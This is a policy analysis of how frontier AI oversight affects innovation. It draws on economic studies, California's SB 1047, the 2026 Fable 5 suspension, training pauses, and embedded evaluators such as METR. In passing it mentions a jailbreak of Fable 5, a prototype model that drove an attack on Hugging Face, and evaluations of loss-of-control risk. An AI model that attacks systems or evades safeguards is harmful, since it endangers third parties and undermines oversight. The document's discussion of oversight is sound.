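| Time to build a model | Releases a year, no review | Releases a year, work continues during review | Releases a year, work stops during review |
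|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6.1 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

A review that blocks only the public release does less to hold back research, because the developer's staff can still use the finished model, including to do science or build its successor. Anthropic's mathematicians would not have been delayed, but university laboratories and drug companies would have had to wait. The developer also loses 45 days of sales and customer feedback from each model, which could slow its later research somewhat. A review that blocks internal use delays the developer's research directly. Lorica mentions proposals that would go further and require three to nine months of public use before a developer could use a model in its own research. Lorica doubts that public use would reveal the dangers of giving a model access to a laboratory's training systems.

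Reviewers can also work while the developer is still finishing the model. A June 2026 presidential order invites companies to submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the order keeps the review voluntary, forbids compulsory licensing, and limits the period because a longer one might slow American innovation. A developer that would have spent those 30 days on its own tests anyway loses little time.

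Opponents have good reason to doubt that a short review would stay short. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gives the example of American environmental reviews, which sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed the clean energy projects that environmentalists want. Lawsuits add to the delays. Legislators can reduce this risk by letting a release go ahead if the reviewer misses the deadline, but the reviewer would then need enough staff to finish on time.

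### Uncertainty about the rules

Developers can plan around a known delay more easily than around an unpredictable government. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so it could interrupt the company's research as well as its sales.

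Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It replied that the method it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that government and private testers had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Anthropic argued that nearly all new releases would stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but its complaint about the missing explanation does not depend on who was right about the jailbreak.

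Access began to return on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in exchange to search for security weaknesses itself, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. The interruption lasted less than half as long as a 45-day review, but it affected people who had already built the models into their work.

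Londoño considers this kind of informal control worse than an agency that licenses AI as the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Londoño predicts that a licensing agency would fall under industry's influence and punish politically unpopular companies, but it would at least have to give technical reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. A later Cato Institute release, *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), criticises the government's voluntary tests because, according to press reports, the government did not plan to publish the testing framework.

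These complaints support a clear law more than they support delaying oversight. The United States had no binding federal law on frontier models in June 2026, but that did not protect Anthropic from sudden intervention. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and Londoño wants Congress to set clear limits that apply only to significant risks.

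Clear laws are hard to write while the technology is changing. Gaske (2023), in *Regulation Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models*, argues that regulators can have only two of three things: innovation, lower systemic risk and clear requirements. Exact rules can miss new dangers, while broad standards leave developers unsure what is required. Gaske would give up some clarity and hold AI providers liable for injuries that known, practical technical advances could have prevented. But changing technology did not cause all the uncertainty in the Fable case. A government can publish a deadline, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal even if it expects to revise its technical tests every few months.

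### Trade secrets

A developer may spend heavily on a better training method because it expects to use the method before its competitors do. If the law made the developer publish the method, competitors could copy it for much less, and the developer would have less reason to look for another.

Disclosing secrets to an inspector causes much less damage than disclosing them to the public. California's 2024 bill would have required a developer to publish a redacted version of its safety plan and share the plan with the state's attorney general. Confidential disclosure still carries some risk, since officials can leak documents and an auditor may work for two competitors. Protecting secrets also means the public sees less of the evidence, as readers of METR's report on Anthropic found.

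### Open models and universities: the case of SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 produced the fullest public argument over whether oversight would damage research. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. It would also have applied to versions that somebody had spent at least $10 million modifying. Under the main duties listed in Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling disasters such as mass-casualty attacks, write a safety plan, assess each model before using or releasing it, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut their models down.

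The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li became the bill's best-known academic critic. Li (2024), in a commentary for Fortune, made three main claims:

- Developers could not foresee every use of their models, so liability for misuse would make them defensive.
- Programmers would hesitate to build on an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, if its creator might shut it down.
- Universities, which depend on open models for teaching and research, would suffer most.

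Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* reports that Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, shared her concerns. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* adds that outsiders find flaws by examining published model weights, so fewer open models could mean less safety research.

Bengio (2024) answered Li nine days later in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He called the bill a bare minimum because it let developers assess their own risks and exempted any model that cost less than $100 million. He also pointed out that the shutdown duty covered only models still under the developer's control, an exception meant for open models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same correction. Li was building an AI startup, and the office of Scott Wiener, the senator who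 wrote the bill, had helped arrange Bengio's article.

Li conceded in her article that academic models fell below the threshold, but feared they would cross it if governments gave universities much more computing power. That was a distant prospect. Klyman, Bao and colleagues, including Li, found in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) that no university could build a system to match industry's and that companies had more than 1,000 times as much computing power.

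Her concern about open models was stronger than the dispute over the shutdown duty suggests. A company that had to take reasonable care before release might decide not to publish its best models, and universities, which the law would not cover, would then lose access to them. Bengio accepted that the bill would demand real precautions from developers of very advanced open models, and he thought this was right because a release cannot be undone. The two disagreed more about whether losing some of the most capable open models would be worth it than about whether the bill might cause that loss.

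SB 1047 also raised a difficulty for exploratory research. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, criticised what she called premature requirements based on underdeveloped science. A developer trying an unfamiliar training method cannot predict what the model will be able to do, so strictly requiring proof of safety could discourage the experiment. The bill required only reasonable care, not proof, and exempted small experiments. A law that treated all dangerous model behaviour as a violation could hinder safety researchers even more, because they sometimes have to provoke such behaviour to study it.

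Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its threshold. Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also wrote that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of large systems. But he agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

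The blogger TheZvi, who supported the bill, replied that Newsom had identified the right question but answered it wrongly, because the bill was meant to make developers build the most capable future models safely rather than to restrict their use afterwards. Newsom's objection that the bill missed small models also conflicts with Li's worry that it might one day reach universities. If a legislature followed his advice and covered small, specialised models according to their risk, it could impose duties on the startups and laboratories that Li wanted to protect. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to propose new guardrails, and their work led to the California report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues.

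### Competition with China

Some opponents of early oversight would accept most of the drawbacks above if every country faced them, but they worry that the United States would slow down alone. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, quote Trump as saying that the country leads China and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, describes how the same concern influenced Trump's decision in January 2025 to cancel an order that had required developers to share safety test results with the government.

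If a very capable model brings military and economic power, a country that falls behind might not catch up, and the rules it had imposed on its own companies would not bind the country in the lead. People who worry about catastrophic risk may even prefer a careful American company to have a long lead, because it would then have time to stop and test. On this view, oversight should start late, once the lead is safe or China accepts similar limits.

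How much of its lead a country would lose depends again on what the review delays. Suppose that American and Chinese developers each finish a model every 60 days and that the Americans are three models, or 180 days, ahead. If a 45-day review delays only public releases, the American lead in released products falls to 135 days and stays there, while the lead inside the laboratories does not change. If the review also pauses work on the next model, the Americans finish a model only every 105 days. The Chinese developers then catch up after 420 days, having built seven models to the Americans' four.

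Some oversight could protect the American lead in AI. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the research without doing it, so security inspections would serve the same purpose as Trump's policy. A law that applies to everyone who sells in the country also covers foreign companies there. Fortune (2024) reports that Wiener called the claim that developers would leave California a "tired argument", because his bill would have applied to any company serving Californians. This reasoning is weaker internationally, since a Chinese developer can do without American customers.

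The United States also has ways to slow China. In November 2026 it moved to require licences before data centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, could supply customers there with advanced American chips. The measure was intended to keep China from using computing power abroad. China's stated position also allows for some limits on AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. But a speech does not bind Chinese developers, and an American official who doubts Xi's sincerity would still have reason to fear slowing down alone.

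### When only the largest developers have duties

If a law covers only a handful of very large developers, fixed compliance costs matter little. A $5 million bill cannot seriously harm a company with a budget of $10 billion, and startups and universities pay nothing. Such a law also doesn't favour established companies the way a broader one can, because only they have to comply. It applies to newcomers only once they have raised enough money to compete with those companies. Companies just above the threshold may still find the costs heavy.

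A narrow trigger spares small developers the paperwork, but the other drawbacks of oversight largely remain because they arise from the newest models, which the law covers. A small company that builds its product on a frontier model still has to wait for the review. A university has no reports to write, but it loses research material if a large developer stops publishing weights. Trade secrets are most valuable at the leading companies, and the race with China is mainly between companies of that size.

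These remaining burdens depend more on what the law requires than on how many companies it covers. Winter and Bullock argue that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. Confidential reports, incident reporting and better security during training are plausible examples, because a developer can do them while its research continues. Compulsory approval before internal use would delay research, because researchers would have to wait for a decision.

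## What studies have found about regulation and innovation

Economists have measured how regulation affected innovation in several industries, including medical devices, mobile apps and manufacturing. They count patents, new products, new companies or investment deals, because they cannot count ideas directly. They also estimate what would have happened without the rule, usually from similar companies or products that the rule did not cover. The studies described here did not observe AI developers, so the percentages they report are poor estimates of how much a frontier AI law would affect innovation. Many of the causes of the effects they found could also operate in AI.

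### Approval before sale: medical devices

Licensing AI models would closely resemble the regulation of medical devices, many of which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear before they can be sold. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices generally just register their facilities. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that a new product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and makers of Class III devices generally need clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey in which 204 mostly young companies estimated that the process cost them an average of $24 million for Class II devices and $75 million for Class III.

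Approval can also penalise the company that goes first. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that pioneers spent 34% longer in approval than the companies that followed them, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies a wait of about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. By Stern's rough calculation, the extra wait costs a pioneer the equivalent of more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier research on medicines, however, had found that pioneers had a regulatory advantage.

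The first AI developer to submit a model with an unfamiliar ability could face the same handicap, since reviewers would have no earlier case to compare it with. If reviewers met the deadline, though, a 45-day review would last only about a fifth as long as the extra wait Stern measured.

Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved types of medical devices into a lower class with looser rules. Companies find these decisions hard to predict. Rogers compared the devices that moved with similar ones that did not, before and after each change. Twelve types, including soft contact lenses, went from Class III to Class II. A larger group, including ventilator tubing, went from Class II to Class I.

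| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | More than doubled | Up 62%, but uncertain |
| New companies filing patents | Up 164% to 284% | Up 72% |
| Prices of related medical procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Hospitalisations linked to the devices | No clear change | Down 61% to 71% |

Some of the largest percentage increases start from very small numbers. FDA records show that the number of newcomers to a typical device type rose 600% after a move to Class II, from 0.1 to 0.7 a year. Companies with the least experience of FDA approval submitted about 850% more products after the change, compared with about 50% more for the most experienced. This supports the claim that approval costs protect established companies.

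The fall in hospitalisations is more surprising, and Rogers attributes it to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave makers of many Class II devices some protection against claims from injured patients. Moving a device to Class I removed that protection, so its maker had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved most at large companies. Lawsuits deter small companies less, because a small company that injures many people can go bankrupt before paying them all. When the FDA relaxed its rules in 2015 for devices whose makers had no such protection to lose, safety did not improve.

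Opponents of licensing AI can fairly cite these results as evidence that approval rules suppress innovation and that liability can sometimes replace them. But the FDA chose established types of devices that it already considered low-risk for their class. Rogers also found that the results depended on the age of the device type. On average, a type had to be about 30 years old before moving it to Class II was unlikely to make safety worse, and 63 years old for a move to Class I. General-purpose AI models are far younger. In Rogers's view, relaxing rules while people are still discovering how a product fails can encourage innovation but raise the risk.

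Liability would also be a weaker substitute for regulation in the frontier AI cases that worry people most. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for most ordinary injuries, but even the largest developer, like Rogers's small device makers, could not pay for the harm from a pandemic.

Patent counts also don't measure how much testing helps buyers learn which products work. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared the United States with the European Union, which required less testing of medical devices. They found evidence that the stricter American requirements produced valuable information. They then built a model of the market that weighed this information against the cost and delay of testing. In this model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy with the greatest total benefit, while the EU could have gained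 from more testing. Monitoring devices after sale could have added to the benefits.

This result is compatible with Rogers's because Grennan and Town studied high-risk heart devices, for which testing can reveal a lot, while Rogers studied established devices of low to moderate risk. Both results concern rules that keep a product off the market until somebody approves it. They are much weaker evidence about a law that requires a developer to publish a safety plan or report incidents, because the developer can sell its product without waiting for approval.

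### Privacy rules: apps and start-up investment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits how companies may collect and use personal data, but does not require them to get approval before selling a product. It covers any company that handles the data of EU residents, wherever it is based. Authorities can fine violators up to 4% of yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

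Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers still in business, so it may understate the effect.

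Janßen and colleagues think the loss of existing apps mattered less than the fall in new ones. Developers knew how many users their existing apps had and mostly withdrew unpopular ones, but they could not know which new ideas would succeed. If success were completely unpredictable, halving the number of new apps would also halve the number of eventual hits. The data were close to this extreme, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the fall in new apps would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by 32% in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy.

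A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputed that GDPR had caused the loss of a third of the world's Android apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it began its first large removal of outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from the Play Store in a single day, over a month before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the total number in its store hardly changed that spring. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, which makes it harder to believe that a European law caused such a large loss worldwide.

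These objections are strong for the apps that disappeared but weaker for the fall in new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. However, the decline had started in both stores before GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues interpret this as developers preparing for the law, but a general slowdown in app development would have looked the same. Because GDPR applied so widely, researchers had no good group of unaffected apps for comparison. The fall is well documented, but how much of it GDPR caused remains uncertain.

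Investment is easier to compare because investors can choose between European and American companies. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jia, Jin and Wagman examined venture investment, which is money put into young companies in return for a share of ownership, from January 2014 to April 2019. According to the publisher's summary, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021), the number of monthly deals in EU companies fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. The fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old.

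A fall measured against another region can exaggerate the total loss. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and investors move 10 of Europe's deals to the United States. Europe has lost 10% of its deals and the world has lost none, but Europe now has 18% fewer deals than the United States. Comparing Europe with countries outside the United States gave similar results, which makes this problem less serious. The effects were largest in the first six months, and the data end less than a year after the law took effect, so they cannot show whether investment later recovered.

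A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separated investors by location. It found that the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in American companies. Deals by European investors fell by 12.98%, but not statistically significantly. American investors also became more likely to join a deal led by a European, who presumably understood the local rules better. Two of the four researchers acknowledged support from the organisation Data Catalyst.

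GDPR resembles a broad AI law more than a frontier one. It affected a very large number of companies, many of them tiny, and hurt the youngest most. A law that imposed similar duties on every startup using an AI model could plausibly have similar effects, including the loss of products whose success nobody could have predicted. A narrow frontier law would spare those startups. Investors might still hesitate to back a company that hoped to join the frontier, but they could use the threshold to estimate when the law would apply to it.

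The investment studies also suggest when to measure the effect of an AI law. Jia, Jin and Wagman found much smaller effects between GDPR's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterwards. The duties in the EU's AI Act begin in stages, so a study that compared investment before and after the law's adoption could miss most of its effect. If a company announces before the duties apply that it will invest elsewhere or delay a European release, that is a forecast by someone with an interest in the outcome. Once the duties apply, researchers can check whether the company did what it said, but they still have to work out what it would have done without the law.

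### The Porter hypothesis

Some regulation appears to increase innovation. In 1991 Michael Porter, a business strategist at Harvard, argued that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. Porter and Claas van der Linde later argued that pollution is often a sign of wasted resources, so a company that must pollute less may find a cheaper way to make its product. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. The hypothesis applies to well-designed rules, and Porter and van der Linde accepted that innovation does not always cover the cost of complying.

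Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, separate three versions of it:

- The weak version holds that well-designed environmental rules prompt innovation, whether or not the company gains from it.
- The strong version holds that this innovation often saves or earns more than the rules cost.
- The narrow version holds that flexible rules, such as a tax on pollution, prompt more innovation than rules that prescribe a particular method.

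Critics of the strong version ask why a company would need a regulator to show it a profitable improvement. Its defenders give two main answers. Managers may put off investments that cost money now and pay off later, and a rule can force them to invest. Companies may also spend too little on research that their competitors can copy. If a rule makes every company invest, they can all end up better off.

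The argument about copying fits AI safety research fairly well. A developer that finds a better way to isolate its agents pays for the research, but its competitors can adopt the method once they learn of it. A requirement that applied to all developers would give each of them a reason to work on the problem, and none would fall behind by doing so.

The evidence for the weak version of the Porter hypothesis is reasonably good. Ambec and colleagues report that Jaffe and Palmer found that when American industries' spending on pollution control rose by 1%, their research spending rose by 0.15%. Jaffe and Palmer found no significant change in the total number of patents, but several later studies that counted only environmental patents found an increase. In *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 58 papers and concluded that environmental regulation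 generally increased green innovation.

Researchers agree much less about the strong version, which holds that the innovation pays for itself. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, gathered 103 publications and noted how little consensus they had produced on this question. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says the evidence is inconclusive and that results vary depending on whether researchers study companies, industries or countries. The effects may also depend on national conditions. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, found that environmental taxes increased productivity and research spending in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones.

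Companies can file more green patents without innovating more overall if they move researchers from other work, much as an AI developer might move engineers from building models to testing them. Ambec and colleagues cite a study of American paper mills in which stricter pollution rules tended to divert investment from productivity to pollution control. A law on AI safety could therefore produce more safety research and still slow progress elsewhere. Whether that is a loss depends on how much the safety research is worth.

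The narrow version of Porter's hypothesis is harder to apply to AI. An environmental regulator can measure how much sulphur a factory emits, tax each tonne and let the factory decide how to emit less. There is no similar way to measure how likely an AI model is to help someone build a weapon, so an AI regulator may have to prescribe tests and procedures. Porter expected such rules to prompt less innovation than rules that let firms choose their own methods.

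In the 1970s, American air pollution rules were stricter for new sources than for existing ones, and one study found that electric utilities kept their old equipment longer as a result. An AI law that covered only newly trained models could similarly encourage developers to keep extending old models.

### Companies that stay below a threshold

French labour law provides some of the best evidence on how companies respond to a threshold. When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and meet several other requirements. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used tax records matched to patents to study 182,347 companies from 1994 to 2007, all with between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data.

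Many French companies stopped growing just before the threshold of 50 employees. About three times as many had 40 to 45 employees as had 50 to 55. Larger companies were generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share with a patent dropped suddenly just below 50 employees. It then rose again, though more slowly than it had among small companies. Aghion and colleagues found no such slowing at 50 employees in British and American data, which suggests that French law was responsible.

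Companies just below the threshold might have differed from the rest in some other way, so Aghion and colleagues also tested how 20,640 exporting manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their products grew for reasons outside their control. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, apparently passing up chances to innovate because growth would have taken them over the threshold.

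Aghion and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In the model, a company is a collection of products, each successful innovation adds one product, and the number of employees rises in proportion to the number of products. The regulation works like a tax at rate τ on the profits of companies with 50 or more employees. A company already subject to the tax keeps a share 1 − τ of the profit from its next product. A company one product short of the threshold would owe the tax on all its products if it added another. If that brought its total to n products, the tax would reduce the reward for adding the last one by a share τn.

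A company's research effort per product is proportional to:

(reward from the next product)^(1/(η − 1))

Here η describes how quickly research becomes more expensive as a company does more of it. Aghion and colleagues set η at 1.5, based on earlier research, so the exponent is 2 and effort varies with the square of the reward. They estimated τ from the patent data. Above the threshold, patents increased with company size at only 94.9% of the rate below it. Solving (1 − τ)² = 0.949 gives a tax of about 2.6%. With their other values, a company of 50 employees has just over 14 products, which gives the following results:

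| Company's position | Cut in the reward for its next product | Cut in research effort per product |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 50 employees | None | None |
| One product short of the threshold | About 37% | About 60% |
| Above the threshold | 2.6% | About 5% |

In the model, the regulation reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. The estimate is imprecise. Given the statistical uncertainty in τ, the middle half of the results ranged from about 1% to 10.5%. Changing η to 1.3 raised the loss to 9.2%, and changing it to 2 lowered the loss to 2.9%.

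The threshold mainly discouraged small improvements. Among the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most, the drop below 50 employees was barely visible. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a company willing to cross the threshold would rather pursue a large innovation than one that leaves it just above the threshold. Findings from other studies of labour law differ on the size and kind of effect. Aghion and colleagues cite one study that found more innovation after American states strengthened protection against dismissal, and another that found harm to radical innovation but not to small improvements.

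An AI developer near a threshold would have a similar reason to stay below it, but far fewer companies would be in that position. France has thousands of companies with about 50 employees, while a frontier AI law might have two or three developers near its threshold at any time, with the leading companies far above it. Researchers could not detect a cluster just below the threshold with so few companies, though they might learn something by asking a developer why it had cancelled a training run.

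Staying below a regulatory threshold is not always a loss to society. If a developer avoided a capacity-based trigger by training a less powerful model, it would also avoid some of the danger that the law was meant to control. But if it built an equally powerful model by a method that the trigger did not count, it would escape the duties without reducing the danger. Under a developer-size test, which limits duties to companies above a given revenue or research spending, a company might turn down customers or split itself in two to stay under the limit, without making its models any safer.

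A legislature could make crossing the threshold less expensive by introducing duties gradually. In the French model, if the tax applied only to products added after the threshold, a company just below it would lose 2.6% of the reward for its next product instead of 37%. But most of the total loss in innovation would remain, because about four-fifths of it came from existing companies doing less research, chiefly those already above the threshold. They innovated less because their burden grew with every new product.

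The kind of duty therefore matters as much as the position of the threshold. A yearly report that costs the same however many models a company builds might discourage a developer from crossing the threshold, but it would give a developer already above it little reason to do less research. A review of every new model would work more like the French tax, because each additional model would bring more delay and expense.

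## The points in a model's life at which oversight can begin

Reviews slow research most when researchers have to wait for them, so the burden of oversight depends partly on when in a model's life it begins. It can begin before training, during training and internal use, before public release, or after release or an incident. Suppose a developer starts pretraining a model on 1 February, finishes on 1 June, gives the model to its own staff the same day and releases it to the public on 1 September. A regulator with a right to know about large training runs would hear of the model at least seven months before any customer could use it, while one that relied on customers' complaints would hear nothing until September.

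### Before training

Before training starts, an overseer has no model to examine, but the developer can give it test results from the previous model and a plan covering the expected compute, the data, the security of the computers and the planned tests. The earlier results may be the best available evidence about the next model. An overseer that only has a right to be notified can ask questions and prepare its own tests, while one with the power to approve training can also delay the run until the developer fixes a problem.

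Checks before training are well suited to catching poor security, because nobody can steal a model's weights before they exist. They miss any ability or fault that appears only during training. Notification costs the developer little, but a refusal of permission to train could leave very expensive chips idle or doing less valuable work.

Anthropic recently imposed such a delay on itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few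 months apart. A company three months ahead would lose about half its lead. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Each company decided for itself when to stop, so neither case shows whether a regulator could make that decision well.

Amodei would let a government make that judgement. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a two-part commentary on the essay, that companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. A government could also block the training run. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model that it thought too capable for its safeguards even if no harm was imminent. The agency would have to predict the model's abilities from earlier models or partly trained versions. If its prediction was wrong,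 it could allow a dangerous run or block a harmless one.

### During training and internal use

Once training has begun, an overseer can test partly trained versions of the model and later the version that staff use. It can also ask for internal test scores, records of what AI agents did, reports of security failures and interviews with employees. Depending on its powers, it can publish what it finds, demand changes or stop the company from using the model.

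Oversight at this point can catch dangers in models that never reach the public, such as the prototype that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face. It reveals little about how millions of customers, including criminals, would use a model. It also takes up staff time, risks exposing the developer's secrets, and stops research if staff must wait for permission.

Internal use has become the most disputed starting point because companies hold stronger models than they release and use them to build successors. A rule that begins at release misses this work and can give outsiders a false idea of how fast the technology is advancing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised one estimate of the company's progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz also quotes the policy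 analyst Peter Wildeford as saying that the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included.

Holding a model back for safety can lengthen the time between its first use inside the company and its release. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse, according to Parekh. The pause protects the public from people who would misuse the models. But if oversight began only at release, it would not cover those models during the pause, and Anthropic's staff could go on using them.

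Opponents of oversight of internal use can reply that a delay at this point holds back research most directly. An internal model also has far fewer users than a public one, all of them employees the company can monitor. These are good reasons to avoid a general approval requirement, but weaker objections to inspection that goes on while researchers work.

Amodei has moved towards earlier intervention during 2026. In June he wanted the government to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposal goes beyond the duties that some laws already place on internal use. It includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. He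 suggests that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which its safety and security staff may use the model.

The length matters a great deal if outside testers get access only shortly before release. In the invented timetable, a rule requiring access 45 days before release would admit testers on 18 July, 47 days after staff had started using the model:

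| Waiting period | Model can start improving its successor | Outside testing before then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 June | None |
| 14 days | 15 June | None |
| 60 days | 31 July | 13 days |
| 90 days | 30 August | 43 days |

A 14-day wait gives the company's own safety staff some time but ends more than a month before these testers arrive. Outsiders would need access from the first day of internal use to make use of a short wait, and embedded evaluators could have that access.

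### Embedded evaluators

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes the commitment in full. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Unlike a tester who sees only one release, an evaluator who stays for months can follow a problem from one model to the next.

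METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess the risk of losing control at each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time. METR then ran a pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time. The pilot covered only one month, but it showed that four competitors could all give the same evaluator access without a law requiring it.

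Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires their presence and can impose severe fines, whereas an evaluator invited by a company has no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned much less than the company's engineers, many would eventually apply for jobs there, and if the company paid them as much as its engineers, they would depend on it. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

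METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a staff survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR was therefore willing to criticise a company it depended on for access, but it could not make the company act on the criticism or stop it from ending the arrangement.

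A law could combine private expertise with public power. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that any private evaluators should need government approval and that the government should always keep the authority to act when they fail. This would address Karpf's point about legal force better than his point about pay, because a government agency would also struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

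### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the most detailed test so far of what outsiders can learn inside a proprietary developer. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

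*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, even though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR learned when each internal model had become available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. But it worked only from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not test their abilities itself.

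Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. If the central estimate is right, the 47 days before testers arrive in the invented timetable would bring about as much progress as three months did at the old pace.

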